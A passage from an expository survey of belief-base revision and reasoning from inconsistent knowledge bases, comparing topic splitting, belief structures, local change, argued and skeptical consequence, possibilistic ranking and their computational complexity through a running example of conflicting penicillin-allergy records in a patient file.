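For any single consistent input, the two methods allow the same deletions, because entries that imply ¬p with the help of p already imply it without p. But only external revision lets the choice among those deletions differ between inputs that conflict with the same entries. Suppose the doctor learns either "not due for a vaccine, and the guidelines are new" or "not due for a vaccine, and the birth certificate has arrived". In the file with entries 1, 3 and 4, both inputs conflict with exactly entries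 3 and 4. Under internal revision, the doctor must delete the same entries in both cases. External revision adds the input to the base before the doctor chooses, so the doctor may drop the rule in one case and the recorded age in the other, which seems sensible.

Semi-revision adds the input and then consolidates. The input gets no special protection, so the reasoner may delete it. Suppose the file has entries 1, 3 and 4 when entry 2 arrives from the second clinic. Ordinary revision has to accept entry 2 and delete entry 1, but semi-revision can reject either one. If entry 2 had come first and entry 1 later, the base before consolidation would have held the same four entries. A doctor who always repairs a given base in the same way would therefore reach the same conclusion in either order.

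Semi-revision doesn't carry over to belief sets either, since consolidation would produce the same result for every conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a substitute in which the reasoner first decides whether to accept the input and revises only after accepting it. In Makinson's 1997 version, the reasoner rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

### Why a phone number forces a decision about penicillin

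All these methods allow a base to be inconsistent only temporarily. Contracting by a sentence p succeeds only if the remaining entries don't imply p. Under classical consequence, an inconsistent base implies every sentence, including p, so any successful contraction leaves a consistent base, whatever the reasoner wanted to remove.

When the receptionist adds the patient's new phone number (f) to the full file, internal revision starts by removing ¬f. None of the four entries mentions a phone number, but entries 1 and 2 together imply ¬f by explosion. Neither does so alone, so the two form a kernel for ¬f, and the clinic has to delete at least one of them before it can record the number. The deletion removes the dispute over penicillin from the file, although nobody has learned anything about penicillin and a doctor might have wanted to settle the dispute with a test.

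The receptionist could add the number and remove nothing. The file would keep both conflicting allergy entries, but it would still imply every sentence. To keep both entries and still draw useful conclusions, the clinic needs a different notion of consequence, under which they don't imply anything about phone numbers.

Much of the theory of base change still holds after such a replacement. Wassermann reports that the representation theorem for choosing among a base's remainders holds for any inference operation that is monotone and compact (whatever follows from a set follows from some finite part of it). The postulates are worded the same, but their meaning changes with the logic. Success, for example, now requires only that the removed sentence no longer follow in the chosen logic, even if it still follows classically. This leaves open which part of a base is relevant to a given question.

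### Parikh's separate topics

In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed dividing beliefs into topics by their vocabulary. As Parsia describes the method, a belief set splits over several non-overlapping groups of letters if we can express the whole set with sentences that each use letters from only one group. Parikh proved that every belief set has a unique finest splitting, so the beliefs themselves determine the boundaries between topics and the reasoner doesn't have to choose them.

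The consistent file with entries 1, 3 and 4 has the belief set Cn({a, c, d, e}), so its finest splitting puts each letter in a separate topic. Parikh's relevance postulate requires a reasoner to revise only the part of a belief set that uses the input's topics. If an allergy test comes back negative, the doctor must therefore keep the beliefs about the asthma, the age and the vaccine. The postulate rules out the destructive operation that AGM allowed, which kept only the test result. Within a single topic, however, the reasoner may still discard everything.

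The fine division can also be unhelpful. If the doctor learns that the patient is not due for a vaccine, only the topic of e may change, so the doctor must keep believing that the patient is over 65 and conclude that the vaccination rule is false. Dalal's operator gave the same result for a similar reason. Parsia thinks that many such cases call for splitting a base instead of a belief set. In the base as written, the rule d→e connects the age and the vaccine, so the doctor may doubt either the age or the rule.

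Parikh thought that respecting topics could require a reasoner to break AGM's supplementary postulates. In his example, the input is equivalent to q but written as (p∨q)∧(¬p∨q), so it seems to concern p as well. Parsia answered that treating the two versions differently already violates Extensionality, one of the basic postulates. If the reasoner first rewrites every input using as few variables as possible, the example no longer counts against the supplementary postulates.

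According to Parsia, the finest-splitting theorem holds for predicate logic without equality but fails once the language can express that two things are identical. Such a language can state that only ten things exist, for example, and a claim about the number of patients could then conflict with a claim about the number of doctors, even though the two claims share no vocabulary. Work on splitting continues in other settings. *c-Core closure and syntax splitting for conditional belief bases* (2026), for instance, develops an inference method for conditional rules that has its own splitting property.

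Splitting the belief set doesn't help with the patient's full file, because the file is inconsistent and its belief set is therefore the whole language. A contradiction about the vaccine would generate the same set as one about the allergy. Parsia therefore splits the base without rewriting it. Two entries belong to the same topic if they share a letter or if a chain of other entries connects them. This divides the file into {1, 2}, about allergy and asthma, and {3, 4}, about age and the vaccine.

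A doctor who applies classical logic only within the relevant topic can conclude that the vaccine is due and record a phone number without resolving the dispute. Questions about penicillin and asthma have no useful answer, because entries 1 and 2 together imply every possible answer.

This protection fails once a chain of shared letters connects the question to the conflict. Suppose the clinic adds entry 5, "if asthmatic, due for a flu vaccine" (c→e). Entry 5 shares c with the allergy entries and e with the vaccination rule, so all five entries become one topic. Because that topic includes the contradiction about penicillin, the doctor can no longer conclude that the vaccine is due, even though entry 5 is a further reason to book it.

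### Belief structures that overlap

Samir Chopra and Parikh wanted topics that could overlap. A politician's troubles might affect a war, the war might affect the price of oil, and that might affect the price of a flight to India, but people rarely think about all of these together. Chopra and Parikh's belief structures, or B-structures, consist of several components, each with a set of letters and a set of beliefs. Components may share letters. Each component has to be consistent, but the components may contradict one another.

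To answer whether a sentence is true, the reasoner finds the smallest set of letters that can express the sentence and collects every component that has any of those letters. The answer is one of Belnap's four values. If the collected components contradict each other, the answer is "inconsistent". Otherwise it is "yes" if they imply the sentence, "no" if they imply its negation, and "unknown" if they imply neither.

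In the patient's file, entries 1 and 2 have to go into separate components. If entries 3 and 4 share a third, the answer about the vaccine is "yes", while the answers about penicillin and asthma are both "inconsistent". Entry 5, the rule about asthma, causes less trouble here than it did for Parikh's topics. If it has its own component, a question about the vaccine brings in that component and {3, 4}, but the search stops before reaching the allergy entries, so the answer is still "yes". But the file could also be divided into {1, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. Both components then mention the vaccine, and the answer is "inconsistent".

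An abstract example from Parsia, recast here in medical terms, shows how much depends on the division. Suppose a base has four sentences: the patient takes penicillin; anyone allergic to penicillin doesn't take it; anyone who had a rash after an earlier dose is allergic; and the patient had such a rash. The question is whether the patient is allergic.

| Division of the four sentences | What the search collects | Answer |
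|---|---|---|
| The first two together, the last two together | all four sentences | inconsistent |
| The first two separate, the last two together | all but "takes penicillin" | yes |
| All four separate | only the two general rules | unknown |

Finer divisions avoid some contradictions, but they also separate premises that a proof needs together. In the bottom row, for example, the reasoner has a rule about rashes but never looks up whether the patient had a rash.

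One of Chopra and Parikh's own examples makes the freedom to divide beliefs look worse. An airline has 110 reservations for a flight with 100 seats. If each reservation and the seat limit are all in separate components, and the airline checks one passenger at a time, the system can confirm a seat for all 110. Parsia calls this nonsense and argues that an airline's database should record that the flight is overbooked. This is a strong objection to dividing beliefs just to avoid contradictions.

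Dividing the beliefs by source is less arbitrary. Chopra and Parikh suggest that each component could represent one member of a group, which fits the clinics well. Parsia objects that people contradict themselves too, so there is no reason to require each member to be consistent. He also points out that the components no longer represent topics, since a belief and its negation share a topic but must always go into different components.

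Chopra and Parikh describe two ways to revise a belief structure. In one, non-merging revision, each component that shares letters with the input takes in only what the input implies in that component's own letters. If the structure has a component for contact details, it can therefore record the phone number and keep the dispute about penicillin; otherwise the revision leaves the number out.

An input can have no effect even when the existing beliefs already use all its letters. Suppose one component of a doctor's beliefs contains the belief that a patient takes drug X, another contains the belief that the patient takes drug Y, and a pharmacist reports that the patient doesn't take both. The report implies nothing about X alone or Y alone, so neither component changes and the doctor still believes the patient takes both.

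Merging revision avoids this by combining the relevant components before revising them. The pharmacist's report then has its usual effect, but revising the full file with a negative allergy test would first require combining the two clinics' contradictory entries. Parsia says that Chopra and Parikh don't explain what should happen then.

*Belief Structures and Sequences* (2000), a dissertation from the City University of New York, reports that axioms analogous to AGM's hold for belief structures and that the procedures for answering questions are computationally tractable. Searching a few small components is easier than searching a whole base, but this depends on someone having already found a good division.

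### Local change

*Local change* (Wassermann and Hansson 1999, as a report; Hansson and Wassermann 2002, in a journal) needs no division in advance. It starts from the observation that a person has a great many beliefs but uses only a few at a time. A belief is relevant if it takes part in an argument for or against the sentence in question.

To find the compartment around a sentence α:

1. Find every kernel for α and every kernel for ¬α.
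2. Discard the kernels that are inconsistent, since these imply everything.
3. Combine the entries in the remaining kernels.

If α is a logical truth or a contradiction, its compartment is empty. Local consequence around α is classical consequence from α's compartment. The patient's full file gives these results.

| Question | Consistent kernels for it | Consistent kernels against it | Compartment | What follows locally |
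|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin (a) | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | a and ¬a |
| Asthmatic (c) | {1}, {2} | none | {1, 2} | c and ¬c |
| Due for a vaccine (e) | {3, 4} | none | {3, 4} | e |
| Has diabetes | none | none | empty | neither |

Local consolidation repairs only the compartment around a chosen sentence. The compartment around e needs no repair. To repair the one around a, the doctor has to delete entry 1, entry 2 or both, with the same results as before. Recording the phone number no longer forces this choice. The only kernel for ¬f is {1, 2}, which step 2 discards, so ¬f doesn't follow locally and the clinic has nothing to remove. All four entries stay in the file, and the doctor can still conclude that the vaccine is due.

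The asthma row shows a weakness in step 3. No consistent argument against asthma exists, but the two arguments for it contradict each other about penicillin. Once the method combines them, the contradiction also implies, in classical logic, that the patient doesn't have asthma.

Entry 5 causes the same problem for the vaccine. With the rule that asthmatics are due for one, e has three consistent kernels: {3, 4}, {1, 5} and {2, 5}. Their union is the whole inconsistent file, so both e and ¬e follow. Skeptical consequence handles this case better because it requires a conclusion to follow from each maximal consistent subset separately, and e does.

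Local consequence can also hide a conflict the doctor needs to know about. Suppose the clinic adds to the original file the rule "if not allergic to penicillin, penicillin is suitable" (¬a→s). Entry 2 and this rule form the only consistent kernel for s, and ¬s has none. The compartment leaves out entry 1, which says that the patient is allergic, so a doctor who asks whether penicillin is suitable gets a plain yes. Asking about the allergy would have revealed the contradiction. This is a serious defect in a method meant to find the relevant beliefs.

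The table below compares the three methods on these questions. The belief structure puts entries 1 and 2 in separate components, entries 3 and 4 in the same component, and any added rule in its own component.

| Question | Split base | Belief structure | Local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, original file | yes | yes | yes |
| Asthma, original file | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
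| Vaccine, after adding c→e | inconsistent | yes | inconsistent |
| Penicillin suitable, after adding ¬a→s | inconsistent | unknown | yes |

### Finding the relevant entries

Local change doesn't reduce computation. Wassermann notes that finding a compartment is at least as hard as changing the beliefs in it. Parsia is less worried, because programs for many logics already compute kernels well in practice, even though the worst case remains hard.

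Wassermann's alternative, which requires less computation, measures how far each entry is from the question. Entries that share a letter with the question are at distance 1, entries that share a letter with those are at distance 2, and so on. The reasoner applies classical logic to everything within a chosen distance and can increase that distance if there is time.

In the original file, the vaccination rule is at distance 1 from e and the age is at distance 2, so e follows at distance 2. The allergy entries are unreachable. After the clinic adds entry 5, distance 1 includes only the two rules about vaccines, which aren't enough to derive e. Distance 2 includes the whole file and its contradiction, so no distance gives e without ¬e.

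The approach works better when some things depend on others in a natural order, as in a machine. In *Local Diagnosis*, Wassermann applies it to a circuit with 11 components, described by 22 formulas and 11 assumptions, one for each component, that the component works. An observer finds that two signals, C and F, are off. When C is off, component Y should turn its output on, and component Z should then turn F on, so at least one of Y and Z must be faulty.

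The program starts from the observed signals and follows the connections from inputs to outputs. It retrieves three components and 9 of the 33 formulas and assumptions, then correctly identifies Y and Z as the two possible faults. The third component is irrelevant, but the program never has to examine the other eight components.

Chopra, Konstantinos Georgatos and Parikh used closeness in another way, which Wassermann also describes. They store beliefs in a sequence and add each new one at the end. To answer a question, the reasoner goes through the beliefs from most to least relevant, taking the later one first when two are equally relevant, and accepts each belief that is consistent with those already accepted.

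This solves the problem that entry 5 caused. With the entries in numerical order, the reasoner accepts entries 5, 4, 3 and 2, rejects entry 1, and concludes that the vaccine is due. All five entries stay in the sequence. But the method again favours the clinic that wrote last, so if the rule ¬a→s replaced entry 5, the reasoner would also conclude that penicillin is suitable.

### Tanaka's objection

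Tanaka (2005), in *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change*, criticizes belief structures and local change for assuming that a reasoner can isolate consistent parts of a base. His example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." Someone may believe that it is both true and false, and this single inconsistent belief has no consistent part to isolate. Tanaka adds that a theory of inconsistent belief must at some point explain what follows from contradictory beliefs. He also doubts that a theory of bases counts as a logical framework, since it relies on factors outside logic.

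The complaint about factors outside logic is not very persuasive, because AGM also relies on such factors: it needs a selection function or a ranking of worlds, which logic doesn't determine.

One possible reply to the rest starts from Wassermann's observation that the local inference operators are themselves paraconsistent, since a contradiction somewhere in the base doesn't make everything follow. Hansson and Wassermann also don't assume that the relevant part is consistent. The compartment around the penicillin allergy, for example, contains both sides of the dispute.

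Self-contradictory sentences are still a problem. Suppose a clerk copies both allergy entries into a single one, (a∧c)∧(¬a∧c). A belief structure can't include it, because every component must be consistent. Local change discards it as an inconsistent kernel, so the compartments around the allergy and the asthma are both empty. The doctor can still book the vaccine but isn't told that anyone mentioned penicillin. Parsia objects that joining contradictory sentences with "and" doesn't make them irrelevant to their subject, and admits that his own method of splitting bases doesn't handle such sentences either.

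Tanaka is also right that inference inside the conflict needs an account. All three methods select the relevant beliefs and then apply classical logic to them. If those beliefs include both allergy entries, the doctor can't even conclude that the patient has asthma. With LP, the doctor can draw that conclusion from the same two entries without also deriving that the patient doesn't have asthma.

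## Drawing conclusions without repairing the base: methods and costs since the 1990s

LP reaches the conclusion about asthma by changing the logic. In the early 1990s, a group of computer scientists in Toulouse tried to draw useful conclusions from an inconsistent base while keeping classical logic and deleting nothing. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade stated this aim in the title of *How to Infer from Inconsistent Beliefs Without Revising?* (1995). They had already given two reasons for avoiding repair in *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (1993, republished online in 2013): a base usually has several possible repairs, which lead to different conclusions, and the reasoner can no longer consult what a repair has deleted.

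### Free and argued consequence

An entry is free if it belongs to no minimal inconsistent set. A free consequence is anything that follows from the free entries alone. In the patient's file, entries 1 and 2 (a∧c and ¬a∧c) form the only minimal inconsistent set, so entries 3 and 4 are free. A doctor who relies on free consequence books the vaccine (e) but has no opinion about asthma (c). Adding the rule that asthmatics are due for a vaccine (c→e), which caused problems for split bases and local change, causes none here, because the new rule is also free and entries 3 and 4 still imply e.

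Arieli, Raddaoui and Straßer (2026) argue in *Beyond Consistency* that free consequence, though cautious, can still allow too many conclusions, because some free entries are more closely involved in the inconsistency than others. For example, a doctor might trust the rule about age more than the rule about asthma, because the asthma rule shares a propositional letter with the disputed entries. *Beyond Consistency* recommends its methods, which draw only conclusions with robust support, for decisions that are hard to reverse.

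Argued consequence allows more conclusions. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade define an argument for a sentence as a consistent set of entries that implies it, but would no longer do so if any entry were removed. A sentence is an argued consequence if the base contains an argument for it and no argument for its negation. In the patient's file, c and e are argued consequences, but neither a nor ¬a is, because the file contains arguments for both.

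So far, argued consequence gives the same answers as skeptical consequence. The two relations differ once the clinic adds the rule "if not allergic to penicillin, penicillin is suitable" (¬a→s). Entry 2 and the rule form an argument for s, and there is no argument against it, so s is an argued consequence. It isn't a skeptical consequence, because s does not follow from the subset with entry 1. Argued consequence therefore leads to the same dangerous mistake as local change. If the clinic also records the converse rule, "if allergic, penicillin is not suitable", then entry 1 provides an argument against s, and s is no longer an argued consequence. The doctor's answer thus depends on whether someone recorded an obvious rule, which is uncomfortable.

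Benferhat and colleagues recommend that a system give its argument with every answer. A doctor who reads "suitable, according to entry 2" then knows which clinic to call about that entry.

Argued consequences can also be contradictory as a group, although the method never returns both a sentence and its negation. Let x stand for "the patient has diabetes", which appears nowhere in the file. Entry 1 gives a∨x and a∨¬x, and entry 2 gives ¬a∨x and ¬a∨¬x. All four are argued consequences, since no consistent part of the file implies the negation of any of them. But a∨x and ¬a∨x together imply that the patient has diabetes, and all four together are contradictory. Benferhat and colleagues accept this in order to stay faithful to an inconsistent base, because the answers represent different points of view. A program therefore can't safely store argued consequences and use them as premises later.

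### Comparing the relations

The table lists each relation's answers for the original file. A relation is closed under "and" if it gives p∧q whenever it gives both p and q.

| Relation | Allergy | Asthma | Vaccine | Can give both p and ¬p? | Closed under "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | a and ¬a | c and ¬c | e and ¬e | yes | yes |
| Free | neither | neither | e | no | yes |
| Skeptical | neither | c | e | no | yes |
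| Argued | neither | c | e | no | no |
| Credulous | a and ¬a | c | e | yes | no |
| LP | a and ¬a | c | neither | yes | yes |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | a and ¬a | c | e | yes | yes |

Every free consequence is a skeptical one, and every skeptical consequence is a credulous one. The proof is short.

1. Take a free entry and any maximal consistent subset M. Suppose the entry is not in M. Since M is maximal, adding the entry makes it inconsistent, so the enlarged set contains a minimal inconsistent set.
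2. That minimal set must include the added entry, because M alone is consistent. But then the entry isn't free. So every free entry is in every M.
3. Whatever follows from the free entries therefore follows from every M, since adding premises never removes a classical consequence. This makes it a skeptical consequence.
4. Every finite base has at least one maximal consistent subset, even if it is empty. So whatever follows from all of them follows from at least one, and is a credulous consequence.

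Neither inclusion holds in the other direction. In the patient's file, c is a skeptical consequence but not a free one, and a is a credulous consequence but not a skeptical one. Argued consequence falls between skeptical and credulous. Every skeptical consequence is also an argued one because each M is consistent, so if every M implies a sentence, none implies its negation.

LP doesn't fit into this order because it gives a∧¬a, which is not even a credulous consequence, but doesn't give e, which is a free consequence.

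### Ranked bases and the drowning effect

Reasoners often trust some entries more than others. Possibilistic logic, which Dubois and Prade developed with colleagues, gives each entry a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. If the base is inconsistent, the reasoner adds entries one rank at a time, starting with the most certain, and stops before the rank that would create a contradiction. The conclusions are the classical consequences of the entries added.

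Suppose the doctor trusts the first clinic most, the second clinic less, and least of all the receptionist who typed in the age and the vaccination rule.

| Rank | Entries | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a∧c | 0.9 |
| 2 | ¬a∧c | 0.6 |
| 3 | d, d→e | 0.3 |

Rank 1 is consistent, but adding rank 2 makes it inconsistent. The reasoner therefore keeps only entry 1 and concludes that the patient is allergic and asthmatic. It loses the conclusion about the vaccine because the patient's age and the rule, though undisputed, rank below the contradiction about penicillin.

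In classical logic, a contradiction anywhere makes the whole base unusable, while in possibilistic logic it makes only its own rank and everything below unusable. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues named this the drowning effect in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, and described it as a weakened form of explosion. In the standard example, the top rank contains the fact that an animal is a penguin, and the next contains the rules that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. The lowest rank contains the rules that birds fly and that birds have wings. The rule that birds fly contradicts the higher ranks, so possibilistic logic discards the whole lowest rank, and we can't conclude that the penguin has wings.

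Several remedies keep the ranking but save more of the lower entries:

- Add back every free entry. In the patient's file this restores entries 3 and 4, and the vaccine with them.
- Use Brewka's preferred subtheories. Starting from the top, take as many entries from each rank as fit with those already chosen, and accept what follows from every result of this procedure.
- Use the lexicographic method, which also counts. Among the preferred subtheories, keep only those with the most entries in the top rank, then those with the most in the next rank, and so on.

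Each method gives all the conclusions of the one before it. With the ranking above, all three keep entries 1, 3 and 4. They differ if the doctor trusts the two clinics equally and puts both entries in the top rank. Possibilistic logic then keeps nothing. Adding back the free entries gives the vaccine but not the asthma, and preferred subtheories give both. If a third clinic's note, "not allergic to penicillin", joins the top rank, the lexicographic method also concludes that the patient isn't allergic, because two entries support that conclusion and only one contradicts it.

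Counting is a weak basis for a medical decision, since a clinic could tip the result toward a claim by recording it twice in slightly different words. In *New Inference Relations from Maximal Consistent Subsets* (2018), Konieczny, Marquis and Vesic studied other ways to select among the subsets of an unranked base. Their selections yield more conclusions than skeptical consequence while keeping the properties that logicians usually require of an inference relation.

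Ranking also helps with argued consequence. An argument is as strong as its least certain entry, and the reasoner accepts a sentence if the best argument for it is stronger than the best argument against it. In the ranked file, the argument for the allergy has strength 0.9 and the one against it 0.6, so the reasoner accepts a. The argument for the vaccine has strength 0.3 and there is none against it, so the reasoner accepts e too.

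Benferhat and colleagues go further by attaching both numbers to a sentence, so that a dispute about a premise shows up in the conclusion. If the claims about the allergy are separate entries, a has 0.9 for and 0.6 against. Suppose we add an undisputed rule, "if allergic, wear an alert bracelet". If the rule has certainty 0.8, the bracelet gets 0.8 for and 0.6 against. The doctor can see that the recommendation rests on a contested claim, which ordinary argued consequence would have hidden. If the rule has certainty 0.5, the bracelet gets 0.6 for and 0.6 against, so there is no recommendation. The vaccine keeps its 0.3 for and 0 against. Dubois and Prade develop these ideas in *A possibilistic analysis of inconsistency*, where they also look for ways to use entries that would otherwise drown.

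### Drowning and the AGM postulates

Nebel (1994) found the same effect in belief revision. *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* describes cut revision, which keeps the ranks from the top down for as long as they are consistent with the input, then adds the input. Linear revision also starts from the top, but when adding a whole rank would cause an inconsistency, it drops that rank and continues to the next.

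Suppose the consistent version of the file has entry 1 in the top rank and entries 3 and 4 below it, and an allergy test comes back negative. Cut revision stops at entry 1 and keeps only the test result, while linear revision drops entry 1 and keeps the age and the vaccination rule.

Nebel proved that cut revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates, and that every operation satisfying them is a cut revision of some ranked base. The same is true of linear revision. The postulates therefore give no reason to prefer the method that saves the vaccine. Imitating linear revision with cut revision requires rewriting the base, and the most natural rewriting turns n ranks into 2ⁿ−1.

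### Why skeptical and credulous answers are expensive

Drawing conclusions from a contradictory base can take more computation than repairing it. In the worst case, most of the relations above are harder to compute than classical consequence, and some are harder than AGM revision.

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and one can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. Besides the classes from the first section, we need Δ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may call a perfect consistency tester, with each call counting as one step. Δ₂ᵖ includes NP and coNP and lies inside both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. Δ₃ᵖ is defined the same way but with a tester for Σ₂ᵖ problems, and it includes all the other classes mentioned here.

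Cayrol, Lagasquie-Schiex and Schiex (1996) worked out most of the costs in *Non-monotonic reasoning*. Credulous consequence is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

A fast method for deciding credulous consequence would give a fast method for every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. The standard complete problem for that class is to decide whether we can set some of the letters in a formula H, p₁ to pₙ, so that H is true however we set the others. To reduce this to credulous consequence, take the base {p₁, ¬p₁, …, pₙ, ¬pₙ}. Each maximal consistent subset contains one member of each pair, so the subsets correspond one-to-one to the ways of setting the p's. H is therefore a credulous consequence of this base exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes.

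Skeptical consequence is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and here the difficulty is in checking that a subset is maximal. Suppose we add the entry H∧s to the same base, where s is a new letter. A subset that sets all the p's can include this entry only if some setting of the other letters makes H true. So s follows from every maximal consistent subset exactly when H is satisfiable under every setting of the p's, and deciding whether this holds is the standard Π₂ᵖ-complete problem.

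The same base shows that free consequence is just as hard. None of the p's is free, so s is a free consequence only if H∧s belongs to every maximal consistent subset. Free consequence is also no harder than Π₂ᵖ. To show that a sentence isn't a free consequence, one can give an assignment that makes it false and, for each entry in the base that the assignment also makes false, a conflict containing that entry. Free consequence is the most cautious relation in the table, but it belongs to the same class as skeptical consequence because the reasoner must find all the conflicts to know which entries to avoid.

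Deciding whether a sentence is an argued consequence takes two credulous questions, one about the sentence and one about its negation, so the problem is in Δ₃ᵖ. Cayrol and colleagues proved that it is in neither Σ₂ᵖ nor Π₂ᵖ unless the two classes are equal. We can turn a credulous question about φ into an argued one by adding the rule φ→t, where t is a new letter, and asking about t, because the base then gives no argument for ¬t. We can ask whether φ has no argument by adding ¬φ to the base and asking whether ¬φ is an argued consequence.

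Surprisingly, the lexicographic method, which is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, has lower computational complexity than these more cautious relations. Repeated consistency tests determine how many entries each rank can keep. One further test checks whether any assignment satisfies that many entries at each rank and makes the sentence in question false. The counts are enough to tell whether a subset is maximal, so the reasoner doesn't have to search through subsets.

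### What LP gains and loses

*Complexity Results for Paraconsistent Inference Relations* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2002) analyzes the complexity of inference in many-valued logics. Inference in LP is coNP-complete, as it is in classical logic, because a single assignment of true, false or both to the variables is enough to refute a conclusion.

Inference in LP becomes polynomial if the base consists of single letters, negated letters and "or" sentences built from these, and the question is whether some letter follows. If that letter has the value F and every other letter has the value B, every entry is designated unless it consists of the letter alone. So a letter follows from such a base only if the base states it outright, and LP is fast here because it allows almost no inferences. In the patient's file, once we separate the two halves of each allergy entry, a, c and d follow and e doesn't.

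Minimally inconsistent LP recovers the vaccine, but inference is Π₂ᵖ-complete even for these simple bases and questions. Coste-Marquis and Marquis trace the increase in complexity to two independent causes. Exponentially many assignments may have a minimal set of contradictory letters, and all of them must be considered. Checking that even one of them is minimal is also hard. They conclude that the relations they studied are either very cautious or highly intractable, though they also suggest a more optimistic reading, since a richer language for stating the base often makes inference no harder.

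### The cost of revision

Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analysed the main revision operators for propositional logic in 1992. Dalal's operator was among the easiest because it needs only about log n consistency tests for n letters. The nearest world where the input is true is at a distance between 0 and n, and the reasoner can find that distance by repeatedly halving the range. One more test then determines whether a given conclusion holds at that distance.

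Nebel showed that cut revision also needs only about log n tests, because binary search can find the last rank to keep. Linear revision has to test the ranks in turn and is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Revision based on all the preferred subtheories is Π₂ᵖ-complete, just like skeptical inference from them. The difficulty of the computation therefore depends less on whether a method tolerates contradictions than on how many ways of resolving them it considers. A complete ranking leaves only one way, which makes the computation easier, but someone has to supply the ranking.

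Surveys often blur these distinctions. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as coNP-complete in general, citing the 1998 version of Nebel (1996), *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* But Nebel pointed out in 1994 that revision is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in either class. So it can't be coNP-complete unless NP and coNP are the same.

This follows from the postulates themselves. For coNP, if a reasoner who believes only logical truths revises by a consistent sentence, the resulting beliefs are that sentence's classical consequences, so determining what the reasoner now believes means determining classical consequence. For NP, suppose the reasoner believes only that the patient is over 65 (d), and let F be any formula about other matters. The input is "not over 65, or F".

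1. If F is satisfiable, the input is compatible with d. Vacuity then requires the reasoner to keep d.
2. If F is unsatisfiable, the input is equivalent to ¬d. Success and Consistency then require the reasoner to give up d.

Anyone who can tell whether d survives can therefore tell whether F is satisfiable. This holds for every operation that meets the postulates, whatever rule it uses to select what to give up.

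Reasoning about a series of revisions need not be harder than reasoning about one. *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993) studied questions of the form "if p₁ were true, then if p₂ were true, …, would q be true?" Such questions correspond to a sequence of revisions, and answering them is still Π₂ᵖ-complete. If the conditionals inside the question can also be negated, the problem becomes complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

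### Horn entries

Testing for consistency becomes quick if every entry is a Horn sentence, meaning a fact, a denial, a rule such as "if p and q, then r", or several of these joined with "and". This is because one can start from the facts and apply the rules until nothing new appears. All four entries in the patient's file are Horn sentences, but "the patient takes drug X or drug Y" is not.

The complexity of most of the relations then drops by one level. The second column below gives the complexity in the general case. In the third column, the entries for LP and minimally inconsistent LP apply to bases of letters, negated letters and "or" sentences, when the question is a single letter.

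| Method | General case | Restricted case |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | coNP-complete | Horn: P |
| Free | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Horn: in coNP |
| Skeptical | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Horn: coNP-complete |
| Credulous | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Horn: NP-complete |
| Argued | in Δ₃ᵖ | Horn: in Δ₂ᵖ |
| Preferred subtheories | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Horn: coNP-complete |
| Lexicographic | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Horn: Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| LP | coNP-complete | P |
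| Minimally inconsistent LP | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Cut revision | in Δ₂ᵖ, about log n tests | Horn: P |
| Linear revision | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Horn: P |

Restricting the base to Horn sentences doesn't help the lexicographic method, because counting entries reproduces the effect of the sentences that Horn bases exclude. Take the three Horn entries x, y and "not both x and y". If the patient takes drug X, drug Y or both, exactly two of the three are true. If the patient takes neither, only one is true. Keeping as many entries as possible therefore has the same effect as adding the excluded sentence "x or y" to the base.

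If every entry in a Horn base is ranked strictly above or below every other, preferred subtheories and the lexicographic method both run in polynomial time. The reasoner goes down the list and accepts each entry that is consistent with those already accepted. For the patient's file in numerical order, this takes four quick tests and keeps entries 1, 3 and 4. A doctor who doesn't know which clinic to rank first can't use this shortcut. Cayrol and colleagues thought the restriction too severe to be of much practical use.

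### Getting answers anyway

These classes describe the worst case, and a file with one dispute is far easier. If a clinic already knows that its file has k separate disputes, each between two entries, it can answer a skeptical question with 2ᵏ ordinary consequence tests. For three disputes that is eight tests, however long the rest of the file is. In *On the Parameterized Complexity of Belief Revision*, Pfandler, Rümmele and colleagues began a systematic search for features that, like k, make revision manageable when they are small.

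Cayrol and colleagues designed an algorithm for the lexicographic method that does as much work as possible in advance. It gives each entry a switch, a new letter that means "this entry is in use", much as de Kleer's system labelled its assumptions. Adding the switches makes the base consistent, because entries can be turned off. The algorithm then compiles the base into a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one letter at a time and merges identical parts. Each path through the graph receives a penalty for every entry it turns off.

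Each entry carries a penalty greater than the combined penalties of all lower-ranked entries. In the ranked patient's file, entries 3 and 4 have a penalty of 1 each, entry 2 has 3 and entry 1 has 6. The lowest total penalty that restores consistency is 3, from turning off entry 2, which leads to the conclusion that the patient is allergic, asthmatic and due for a vaccine. Finding the path with the lowest penalty is easy once the diagram exists, but the diagram can be exponentially large, and its size depends heavily on the order in which it checks the letters.

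Another option is to reason fully from only part of the base. In *A Unit Resolution-Based Approach to Tractable and Paraconsistent Reasoning*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2004) let the user choose a consistent set of sentences whose classical consequences are all kept. The method applies unit resolution to the rest of the base, using a single letter or negated letter to cross out its opposite in an "or" sentence. If the chosen set stays below a fixed size, running time grows only in proportion to the length of the base. A clinic could put its vaccination rules in the chosen set and leave the allergy entries outside.

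## Databases and ontologies that answer queries despite contradictions, 1999 to the present

Researchers have built systems that compute skeptical answers over databases with hundreds of millions of rows. This is feasible, even though skeptical consequence is Π₂ᵖ-complete in general, because rows are much simpler than arbitrary formulas.

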